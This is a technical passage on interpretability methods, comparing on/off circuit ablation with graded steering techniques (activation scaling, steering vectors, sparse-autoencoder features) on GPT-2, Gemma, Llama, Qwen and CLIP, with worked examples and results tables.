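- Remove each edge of the circuit by itself. With up to about 13 edges, test every subset too. For a larger circuit, remove edges cumulatively from the weakest up, and report how many can go before faithfulness drops.
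- Run the whole search again on bootstrap samples and on newly written prompts. Report the Jaccard index, the containment and the faithfulness of the resulting circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that most runs select, and this reduced circuit then needs its own faithfulness test.
- Test each rediscovered circuit on the prompts that produced the others, and include two searches on the same kind of prompt as a baseline. A drop in faithfulness between variants is evidence of different mechanisms only if it is clearly larger than the drop between those two searches.

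## Why switching components on and off gives no smooth control of strength

A researcher who has found a circuit may want to use it to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make GPT-2 Small a little less sure of "Mary", or to make it answer "John". This requires a steering strength, a coefficient that sets how far and in which direction an intervention pushes the model's activations. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) argue in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* that a circuit doesn't provide one. Researchers isolate a circuit by zeroing or corrupting the components whose attribution scores fall below a threshold. This makes the intervention discrete, so it "cannot smoothly facilitate different intervention strengths and directions". Their proposed alternative, activation scaling, uses a coefficient that can take any value, positive or negative.

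They make this point briefly when discussing related work, without reporting an experiment, but a small example is enough to check it.

### Three edges, eight masks

Suppose three edges contribute 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5 to a logit difference of 5, and a removed edge contributes 0. Removing the highest-scoring edges first gives logit differences of 5, 2, 0.5 and 0. Raising a threshold removes the lowest-scoring edges first, which gives 5, 4.5, 3 and 0. The table shows all eight masks. In its last column, removed edges take their values from a corrupted prompt that swaps the two names, so each contributes the opposite of its usual amount.

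| Edges removed | Removed edges contribute 0 | Removed edges contribute the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 2 | −1 |
| 3.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| 3.0 and 1.5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| All | 0 | −5 |

When removed edges contribute 0, no mask gives 4, more than 5 or less than 0. Switching these edges on and off therefore can't weaken the preference for "Mary" by a fifth, strengthen it or reverse it.

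The swapped names allow a reversal, but the corrupted prompt determines its direction and size, and it cannot go beyond −5. A corrupted prompt with three unrelated names would push towards neither "Mary" nor "John", so the results would look more like the middle column. Zeros have no direction because they only remove what the edge was adding.

### Coarse steps and missing settings

The gaps between the eight values are the smaller problem, because most of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges have tiny effects. If effects added up, a researcher could get close to almost any value between the extremes by choosing which of these edges to remove.

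A mask can't make any single edge act at half strength, double strength or in reverse. The output can still exceed the full model's if the mask drops edges that oppose the right answer, as selecting edges by signed score does. But the output can only range from the sum of the negative contributions to the sum of the positive ones.

Moving the threshold also changes which components are off, not how strongly each one acts. Suppose we want to halve the logit difference in the three-edge example to 2.5. The nearest masks give 2, by keeping only the two weaker edges, and 3, by keeping only the strongest. These similar outputs come from entirely different parts of the model. If the strongest edge also helps with another task, the first mask damages that task and the second does not. A series of masks that lowers the logit difference step by step can therefore have a different side effect at every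 step.

Removing more components also does not always have a larger effect, so the number of components removed is not a reliable measure of an intervention's strength. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of GPT-2 Small's attention heads with their activations on IOI prompts that contain three unrelated names. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 in the published circuit lowered it by about 4.7. Shi and colleagues had seen the same pattern on this task.

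### Gates between on and off

The obvious reply to Stoehr and colleagues is that an edge can be partly on. A gate can pass a share $g$ of the clean signal and a share $1-g$ of its replacement, as in a learned mask.

In the three-edge example, with replacements that contribute 0, setting all three gates to 0.8 gives the missing value of 4, as does setting the strongest edge's gate to 2/3 and leaving the others at 1. With the swapped names, a single shared gate $g$ gives a logit difference of $10g - 5$, which varies continuously from 5 to −5 as $g$ goes from 1 to 0.

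Like learned masks, EAP-IG already mixes clean and corrupted signals. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) puts gates on nodes of several sizes. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) mixes clean and corrupted signals so that it can use gradients to learn to predict a circuit in another model.

Researchers usually make the gates discrete at the end, by rounding them. Sometimes the training objective also discourages intermediate values. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, trained a mask on a small image classifier with a penalty of $\sqrt{1-g}$ per edge. The total penalty is $2\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$ for half-ablating two edges but 1 for ablating one completely and leaving the other alone, so the penalty term favours the second option.

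Rounding makes sense when the aim is an explanation, because a reader wants to know which edges belong to the circuit, and "70% of this edge" doesn't answer that clearly. The graph doesn't require rounding, though. Stoehr and colleagues are right about circuits as researchers usually extract them, but an intervention could also adjust the same edges by degrees.

A gate between 0 and 1 still can't amplify a component's output. Values outside that range are possible. With zeros as replacements, $g = 1.5$ raises the logit difference in the example to 7.5, and $g = -1$ reverses it to −5. But these settings go beyond anything the model computed on either prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments have multiplied feature values by as much as 15, and they doubt that the resulting activations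 are realistic.

### What a half-open gate does to the output

In the three-edge example, the output changes in proportion to $g$ because the effects add up, but in a real network it can stay flat and then jump. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word and blended their residual streams at that word, just after the first layer. They measured how far the model's final activation moved at 50 points along the blend.

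Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word, the output of Qwen2-0.5B changed sharply near the middle and hardly at all near either end. The logit difference between the two predicted words followed a similar curve. Between prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, the typical curve was nearly straight in untrained models, became steeper during training, and was steeper in larger models.

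A gate on a signal of the first kind would behave much like a switch, even if the researcher could set it very finely. However, these experiments replaced the whole residual stream at one position, while a gate on a few edges changes only part of that sum. The jump was also gentler when Janiak and colleagues blended the streams after the seventh layer. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. The cause of the flat stretches is unsettled. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) considers both a mechanism that corrects small errors and a more general robustness that the model acquires in training.

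Other components can also compensate for the ones a gate turns off. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three main name mover heads in GPT-2 Small lowers the average logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Fully closing a gate shared by these three heads would therefore reduce the logit difference by 11%. Removing the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects of all these heads.

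The effect of one gate can depend on how the others are set. If a model multiplies two signals that are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, setting just one gate to 0.5 halves the output, but setting both to 0.5 reduces it to a quarter of its original value.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this kind of dependence in six heads of the IOI circuit. They compared the effect of removing a head's clean signal from a clean run with the effect of inserting that signal into a corrupted run. The difference between the two is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model:

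$$\text{INT} = Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted, head clean}) - Y(\text{clean, head corrupted}) + Y(\text{corrupted})$$

Here $Y$ is the task measure. If the effects are additive, INT is 0. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved each head's activation from its clean value to its corrupted value, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. It was negative for a name mover, which had less effect in the clean run than in the corrupted one, and positive for a head that steers attention away from the repeated name.

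The steady growth, with no sudden jump for these heads, is encouraging for anyone who wants a graded intervention. But a setting that weakens the behaviour by a fifth while the rest of the model runs normally may weaken it by a different amount when other gates have changed. So the researcher has to measure the output over a range of settings, with the other gates set as they will be in use, instead of inferring the strength from $g$.

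### Whether mixed activations are realistic

Half of a signal about "Mary" plus half of a signal about "Nora" may be a vector that the model never produces. On/off masks have a similar problem, because they combine clean and corrupted signals that never occur together. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that fill a disc. If its radius is 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Swapping the second coordinate of the first point for that of the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Blending the two points equally gives (0.5, 0.5), which is inside. If realistic activations lay only on the edge, the blend would be unrealistic too. Whether blending is safer than swapping therefore depends on the shape of the set of activations that the model produces, which researchers rarely know.

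Unrealistic activations are misleading if they produce the expected answer through a route the model doesn't normally use, but harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this by forcing later neurons back into the range they have on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then checking how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. The share was about 30% for subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but that test used an optimised intervention deliberately kept away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

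These results suggest the problem is uncommon for ordinary interventions. But the test is much less reliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, which is probably the more likely fault in a blend of two ordinary activations.

Even with realistic activations, the standard tests of a circuit set every gate to 0 or 1, so they don't test the values in between.

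Hadad and colleagues showed that a circuit that works with one replacement for the removed components often fails with nearby values. They found circuits in small image models using a single replacement, either zeros or means. They then checked whether each circuit stayed close to the full model for every value that the removed components could take as the input varied within a small region. Depending on the model and the replacement, only 33% to 63% of the circuits passed. A search that checked the whole range from the start found circuits of similar size that all passed, but it took minutes to more than an hour per circuit, while the ordinary search took under a second. The range in these tests came from small changes to an image, not from moving between a clean signal and a corrupted one.

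### Cutting edges to reduce toxic text

*Circuit Breaking* used on/off removal to try to stop GPT-2 Small from continuing toxic comments from the internet forum 4chan. Li and colleagues looked for a small set of edges whose removal breaks this behaviour, rather than for a circuit. Their graph has 11,611 edges, fewer than the usual 32,491 because each attention head has one input instead of three.

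Li and colleagues trained the mask to keep the loss low on ordinary web text and high on toxic comments while ablating few edges, then rounded it. The mask cut 12 edges with zeros as replacements, and 84 in a separate run with means. They then prompted each model with toxic text and used a classifier to score the continuations from 0 to 1. The "worst prompts" are those on which the original model scored above 0.9. Lower values are better in every column.

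| Model | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on web text | Loss on web text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut (zeros) | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut (means) | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned on the same aims | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Cutting 12 edges, about 0.1% of the total, reduced average toxicity by 28% with almost no side effects on these measures. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxic output but made the model far worse at predicting ordinary text after a toxic passage. The 84-edge model predicted web text slightly better than the original did, perhaps because its training rewarded that.

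The improvement on the worst prompts may be partly an artefact. Li and colleagues selected those prompts because the original model's continuations had scored high. If the continuations were sampled randomly, a second set from the original model would probably score lower too.

The edited models also kept most of their ability to predict toxic text. Li and colleagues define removing a behaviour as raising the loss on it. But the loss on toxic comments rose only from 4.954 to 5.027 with 12 edges cut, and fell to 4.895 with 84 cut. Removal worked much better in their image classifier. Cutting 400 of its roughly 38,000 edges reduced accuracy on the digit 3 from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

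In GPT-2 Small, the 12 edges are already fully off, so the mask cannot suppress them more strongly, and the model still has a toxicity score of 0.567 on the worst prompts. To reduce toxicity further, a researcher would have to train another mask that cuts different or additional edges, then measure its side effects. The 84-edge model came from a separate training run with a different replacement and a different weight on the toxic comments, so it is not a stronger setting of the 12-edge model. Partly reopening the 12 gates, which were fractional during training, might give a weaker effect, but Li and colleagues report toxicity scores only for the rounded masks.

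## Adjustable interventions on located components

A researcher can locate components with attribution scores or a trained mask and then adjust them by degrees instead of removing them. In activation scaling, the method that Stoehr and colleagues propose, each activation vector $h$ becomes

$$\tilde h = h\,(1 + \beta\alpha)$$

Training sets a separate multiplier $\alpha$ for each location, defined as a combination of layer, token position and point within the layer, such as the MLP's output. The user sets $\beta$, a single steering strength for the whole model. At $\beta = 0$ the model runs as usual. Changing the sign of $\beta$ swaps which locations are amplified and which are weakened.

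In the three-edge example from the previous section, the edges contribute 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5 to a logit difference of 5. If $\alpha$ is 2 for the strongest edge and 0 for the others, the logit difference becomes $5 + 6\beta$, which is 11 at $\beta = 1$ and −1 at $\beta = -1$. Setting $\beta$ to −1/6 gives 4, the one-fifth reduction that no on/off mask could produce.

Zero ablation is the special case $\beta\alpha = -1$, so scaling shares its arbitrary reference point.

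### Training the multipliers

Let $d_\beta$ be the logit difference between the right and wrong answers at strength $\beta$, and $P_\beta$ the model's distribution over next tokens. Training maximises $E + \lambda_F F + \lambda_M M$, where

$$E = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, m - d_{1}) + \max(0,\, m + d_{-1})\big]$$

$$F = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{1} \parallel P_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{-1} \parallel P_0)\big], \qquad M = -\sum |\alpha|$$

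The effectiveness term, $E$, reaches its maximum of 0 when the right answer leads by at least the margin $m$ at $\beta = 1$ and the wrong answer leads by at least $m$ at $\beta = -1$. Stoehr and colleagues call $F$ faithfulness, but it compares the original model with the steered model rather than with a circuit. The minimality term, $M$, pushes multipliers towards 0. The constants $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_M$ set the weights of $F$ and $M$.

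$F$ is meant to leave unrelated tokens alone, but it also penalises the intended change. If the model gives "Mary" 0.60 and "John" 0.02, swapping these probabilities gives a KL divergence of $0.58 \ln 30 \approx 1.97$ even if no other token changes. The objective also covers only $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, so it doesn't control the effect at other strengths.

The usual alternative is to add a steering vector, which changes $h$ to $h + \beta v$. This can turn the activation in a new direction and works even where the activation is zero. Scaling can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the existing activation, but it needs far fewer parameters. For a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, scaling one activation per layer and position takes 912 parameters. Steering vectors at the same places take 1,459,200, because each activation has 1,600 entries.

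Stoehr and colleagues compared the two methods in GPT-2 Small on IOI and on prompts that contradict a known fact, such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". They trained both methods with many combinations of margin and weights, then identified the best trade-offs, which are the settings that no other setting beats on one measure without doing worse on another. Activation scaling accounted for about 85% of the best trade-offs between effectiveness and minimality, and about half of those between effectiveness and faithfulness.

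The 85% is partly due to how minimality is defined, as the number of parameters with an absolute value of at least 0.01. Under this definition, changing one activation in GPT2-XL counts as 1 for scaling and as up to 1,600 for a vector. Counting the locations changed would be a fairer test of how localised each intervention is.

Scaling was also clearly less effective in a test of generalisation. The table gives $E$ with a margin of 0 after training on the capital-city task in GPT-2 Small. The best possible value is 0.

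| Prompts | Scaling | Steering vectors | Dynamic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | −0.99 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| New prompts, same template | −1.57 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| Different template | −2.66 | −2.16 | −2.10 |

On new prompts, scaling fell short of the two required orderings by a total of 1.57 logits on average, compared with 0.12 for vectors. Scaling also did much worse than vectors on the training prompts, so poor generalisation is only part of the problem. All three methods used the same hyperparameters, and tuning them for scaling might narrow the gap.

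Dynamic scaling computes the multiplier from the activation itself:

$$\alpha = g^\top \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Training produces one vector $g$ for each point within each layer, shared across all token positions. Activations aligned with $g$ get a positive multiplier wherever they occur in the prompt. The intervention can therefore still apply to a relevant word when it appears at a new position, whereas ordinary scaling ties each multiplier to a fixed position.

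Scalars steer the model more weakly than steering vectors do, but they may be more useful for locating the activations that matter. When Stoehr and colleagues trained steering vectors five times on one prompt, the vectors' directions differed each time, while the changes in the activations' length were more consistent. On an IOI prompt whose correct answer was "Tom", the trained scalars amplified activations at "Tom" around layers 15 to 20 of GPT2-XL and reduced those at "Anne".

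### Attribution scores as multipliers

Attribution scores can also serve directly as the multipliers, with no threshold. For small $\beta$, scaling several components changes the task measure $m$ by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \beta \sum_j \alpha_j s_j, \qquad s_j = z_j^\top \nabla_j m$$

Here $z_j$ is the output of component $j$, and $s_j$ is the negative of its attribution-patching score for zero ablation. Setting $\alpha_j = s_j$ gives $\Delta m \approx \beta \sum_j s_j^2$, which has the same sign as $\beta$. Components with small scores contribute very little to this sum, so a threshold would make little difference.

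In the three-edge example, the scores are 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and the logit difference becomes $5 + 11.5\beta$. The strongest edge accounts for 78% of any change and the weakest for 2%. The answer flips once $\beta$ falls below about −0.43.

Stoehr and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 Small with three kinds of score for the attention and MLP outputs. Steering with scores from either activation patching or attribution patching flipped the answer, both on the capital-city prompt used to compute the scores and on another prompt about different places. Direct logit attribution scores a component by how much its output directly raises one answer's logit relative to the other's. These scores were on a much larger scale and didn't steer the model successfully.

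This demonstration uses two prompts, so it provides little evidence about how often the approach works. The gradient argument also applies to scores for zero ablation and to small $\beta$. Scores from a corrupted prompt leave out a component's constant output, which scaling changes. None of these scores has a natural unit, so the researcher has to find the useful range of $\beta$ by trial. Trained multipliers avoid this because the training objective is to produce a flip between −1 and 1.

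### Selecting attention heads for whole responses

The logit difference between two tokens is a poor measure of some behaviours, such as answering in verse. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) scores attention heads by their effect on the probability of a whole response. One task pairs an instruction to answer in prose with one to answer in verse. Another asks for a critique of a haiku that the user claims either to love or to hate. Models tend to be sycophantic and praise what the user loves, so the aim is to make them more critical.

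To score a head, they run the model on the original prompt but give that head its activation from the contrasting prompt. The score is

$$\log \pi(r' \mid p,\; z \leftarrow z') - \log \pi(r \mid p,\; z \leftarrow z')$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to a response, $p$ is the original prompt, $r$ is the model's response to it, and $r'$ is its response to the contrasting prompt. A high score means that the head's activation on the contrasting prompt makes verse more likely relative to prose. They rank the heads, select the top $k$% and add a steering vector to each:

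$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,(\bar z' - \bar z)$$

The bars denote averages over the contrasting and original prompts. The user chooses the steering strength $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, the change shifts a head's average output to its average on contrasting prompts. The experiments used values from 1 to 10, so most settings go well beyond that average.

The experiments used three chat models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters. A response counted as a success only if a larger language model gave it top marks for the intended change, fluency and relevance. The table shows success rates averaged over 120 combinations of $\alpha$ and $k$. The main baseline uses probes, which are linear classifiers trained on each head's activations, and selects the heads whose probes best distinguish the two kinds of response.

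| Task | Model | Causal scores | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | Qwen-14B | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Verse | OLMo-13B | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Verse | SOLAR-10.7B | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Criticism | Qwen-14B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Criticism | OLMo-13B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Criticism | SOLAR-10.7B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

These averages include many settings that nobody would choose, so they depend more on how wide the usable range is than on the best achievable result. They also include ten settings that steer every head, where the ranking makes no difference. With the best settings, steering at most 9% of the heads gave success rates of 94–96% on verse and 100% on criticism.

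The high success rates come from the same 50 prompts used to compute the head scores and steering vectors. On other datasets, success fell to about 20–80% for verse and 10–30% for sycophancy. The other sycophancy dataset also changes the task from criticising poems to disagreeing with experts' opinions, so that drop doesn't measure overfitting alone.

Gradient estimates of the scores worked as well as full patching, and both averaged 0.40 across all models, tasks and steering methods. Choosing heads by their zero-ablation scores averaged 0.26, about the same as choosing them at random (0.27). When steering overwrote a head's output with a scaled average instead of adding a difference, probes beat causal scores on verse in Qwen (0.45 against 0.20) and SOLAR (0.33 against 0.13). The best way to choose heads therefore depends partly on the steering method.

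### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i c_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a learned direction called a feature, and most of the coefficients $c_i$ are 0 for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

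*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses features from several layers to steer a model away from a behaviour. It connects two features in successive analysed layers if both are active on the same input and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. This similarity is low, but random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely reach it. Each connection's score is its frequency on prompts that show the behaviour minus its frequency on contrasting prompts. The method keeps the 30 highest-scoring connections above a threshold.

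This is a circuit in a looser sense than elsewhere in the field, because the search ablates nothing. Saadatinia and colleagues describe their criteria as approximations to causal influence. They then average the directions of the selected features in each layer to get a vector $v_l$ and add it to the residual stream:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \lambda v_l$$

One coefficient $\lambda$ controls all the layers, and negative values suppress the behaviour.

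The evaluation compared CircuitSteer with eight other methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using four datasets, two for toxicity and one each for angry text and sycophancy. Each method used the intervention strength that most reduced the behaviour while keeping the text's perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5 times its original level. Only CircuitSteer reduced the behaviour by at least 0.02 within these limits in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and its effect was the largest in three of them.

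Inference-time intervention, an older method that steers 20 heads, was usable in only five combinations but beat CircuitSteer in four of them. On sycophancy in Llama, it lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer by 0.356, compared with 0.156 for CircuitSteer. Instructing the model in the prompt to write politely lowered that probability by 0.202. CircuitSteer's advantage is therefore that it works across more tasks, though its effect is not always the strongest.

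The lower limit on perplexity is also loose. Repetitive text is very predictable, so a large fall in perplexity can be a sign that the model is repeating itself. In one of the component tests on Llama, CircuitSteer's text had 0.12 times the original perplexity and still counted as valid.

### Removing a direction along a circuit's edges

*Seeing Through Circuits*, a paper on vision models, comes closest to combining ordinary circuit discovery with graded steering. CLIP models classify an image by comparing it with text labels, and writing a word such as "orange" on the image can make them choose that label. The paper uses a method based on ACDC to search for the edges responsible for this error. The image with the word is the clean prompt, because it produces the error, and the same image without the word is the corrupted one.

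For each component that sends a signal along the circuit, the method averages the difference between its normalised activations with and without the word. This gives a direction $v$. Steering then subtracts some of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \max(0, c)\, v, \qquad c = \frac{h^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 2)$, so $c = 3$. A strength of 0.5 gives $(1.5, 2)$, and a strength of 1 gives $(0, 2)$, which removes the component along $v$. A strength above 1 reverses the sign of that component. An activation of $(-1, 2)$ is unchanged at any strength because its component along $v$ is negative. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this intervention scales with how much of the unwanted signal is present.

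The table shows averages over 13 attack words for three ways of placing the text. For each placement, the steering strength is the one that reduces the attack's success rate by about 90%.

| Placement of text | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
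| Along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The steering strength was chosen to defeat most attacks, so the accuracies are more informative than the drop in successful attacks. Steering recovered much of the accuracy lost to the written words and had little effect on ordinary images in two of the three cases. Random circuits of the same size didn't both reduce successful attacks and preserve accuracy, which is evidence that the choice of edges matters.

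An image-retrieval test addressed the risk that misleading captions with weapon-related words would rank highly. Steering one of three weapon circuits at a strength of 0.4 reduced the model's retrieval rate for manipulated items from 11.68% to between 4.86% and 5.69%, while average recall on ordinary items stayed level or rose slightly.

### When steering everywhere works as well

Successful steering doesn't by itself show that the selected components were special. Comparisons with random components and with steering the whole model give mixed results.

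On the haiku task, steering a random 3% of heads was enough for a 100% success rate. Verse was much harder to produce by steering random heads, so localisation helped more there. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also added the unscaled vector to every head at once. For some models and tasks, this worked about as well as steering selected heads more strongly, including on new datasets. However, it sometimes made the responses less fluent or relevant.

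Localised steering didn't always have smaller side effects either, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The selection methods that found the smallest effective sets of heads tended to reduce scores the most, while steering every head at $\alpha = 1$ often worked well with little loss. But the small sets needed much larger values of $\alpha$, so both the location and the strength of the steering differed. A fairer comparison would match the methods on steering success and then compare MMLU scores.

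Training the intervention also reduces the benefit of choosing locations carefully. With a supervised method that learns how to edit each head, at least one causal ranking beat a baseline in only 44% of comparisons, versus 94% for the difference between averages. The supervised method can presumably compensate for a poor choice of heads by learning a better edit.

Saadatinia and colleagues tested what each part of CircuitSteer contributes. The table gives the reduction in the behaviour at a fixed strength for each model. A dash means perplexity was outside the allowed range.

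| Variant | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| No similarity requirement | – | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| One layer only | – | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| Random projection instead of features | – | 0.062 | – | – |

The paper concludes that every ingredient is necessary, but its results support this only for sycophancy in Gemma. In Llama, steering a single layer reduced sycophancy more than the full method did and hardly changed perplexity. On toxicity in Gemma, a random projection produced over 80% of the full effect, which suggests that many disturbances make the text less toxic. The trained features mattered much more in the other three columns.

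Keeping more of the circuit brought little benefit. In Gemma, raising the number of connections from 30 to 179 increased the toxicity reduction from 0.229 to 0.244, while median perplexity rose from 35.8 to 45.3. Another control added differences between average activations at the same layers as CircuitSteer. This increased perplexity sharply without increasing the effect, so the number of layers alone doesn't explain CircuitSteer's results.

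On the larger Qwen3.5-27B, however, steering several layers with such differences came close to CircuitSteer. These are the reductions in toxicity at each strength.

| Method | $\lambda = -1$ | $\lambda = -2$ | $\lambda = -3$ | $\lambda = -4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitSteer | 0.212 | 0.344 | 0.419 | 0.451 |
| Average differences, several layers | 0.241 | 0.301 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Average differences, one layer | 0.122 | 0.162 | 0.197 | 0.209 |

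The same $\lambda$ can also give different intervention strengths, because the methods' vectors can differ in length. Comparing the methods' effects at equal perplexity would be more informative than comparing them column by column.

Localisation seems most useful when relatively few components produce the behaviour, as with verse, or when broad steering damages the text. For behaviours that many different changes can produce, it may add little. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect it to matter more for controlling several concepts at once, but they haven't tested this.

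### Why twice the strength isn't twice the effect

A continuous coefficient lets the user choose intermediate settings, but the behaviour needn't change in proportion to it. On Qwen3.5-27B, making CircuitSteer four times as strong only doubled the reduction in toxicity. The first unit of strength reduced toxicity by 0.212, and the fourth by only 0.032.

As Sankaranarayanan and colleagues increased $\alpha$ or the share of heads, the success rate rose, levelled off and then fell. They counted only fluent and relevant responses as successes, so the fall may reflect less fluent or relevant text rather than a weaker tendency towards verse or criticism.

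One likely cause is that transformers rescale the residual stream before each component reads it. Suppose we add $\lambda v$ to a stream $x$, where $v$ is half as long as $x$ and at right angles to it. After rescaling the sum to length 1, its parts along the two directions are:

| $\lambda$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along $v$ | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Along $x$ | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

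Raising $\lambda$ from 4 to 8 adds only 0.08 to the steering signal but nearly halves what remains of the original stream. The steering effect therefore levels off while the model loses the information it needs to write a sensible response. Later components can add nonlinear effects, including the flat stretches and sudden jumps that Janiak and colleagues found when they blended activations.

In activation scaling, multiplying GPT-2's whole residual stream after the last layer by any positive number leaves the output essentially the same, because the final rescaling cancels the multiplier. A negative multiplier reverses the stream's direction. With $\alpha = 1$ at that location, the output therefore barely changes as $\beta$ falls from 0 towards −1, and then changes abruptly. Scaling the stream in earlier layers has a more gradual effect because it changes the size of the existing sum relative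 to the outputs that later components add to it.

A practical way to set the strength is to decide how large an effect is needed, find the coefficient that produces it on one set of prompts, and measure the effect and its side effects on another. *Seeing Through Circuits* does part of this by fixing the reduction in successful attacks at about 90% and reporting the remaining accuracy. Testing weaker and stronger settings shows whether a small error in the coefficient would matter.
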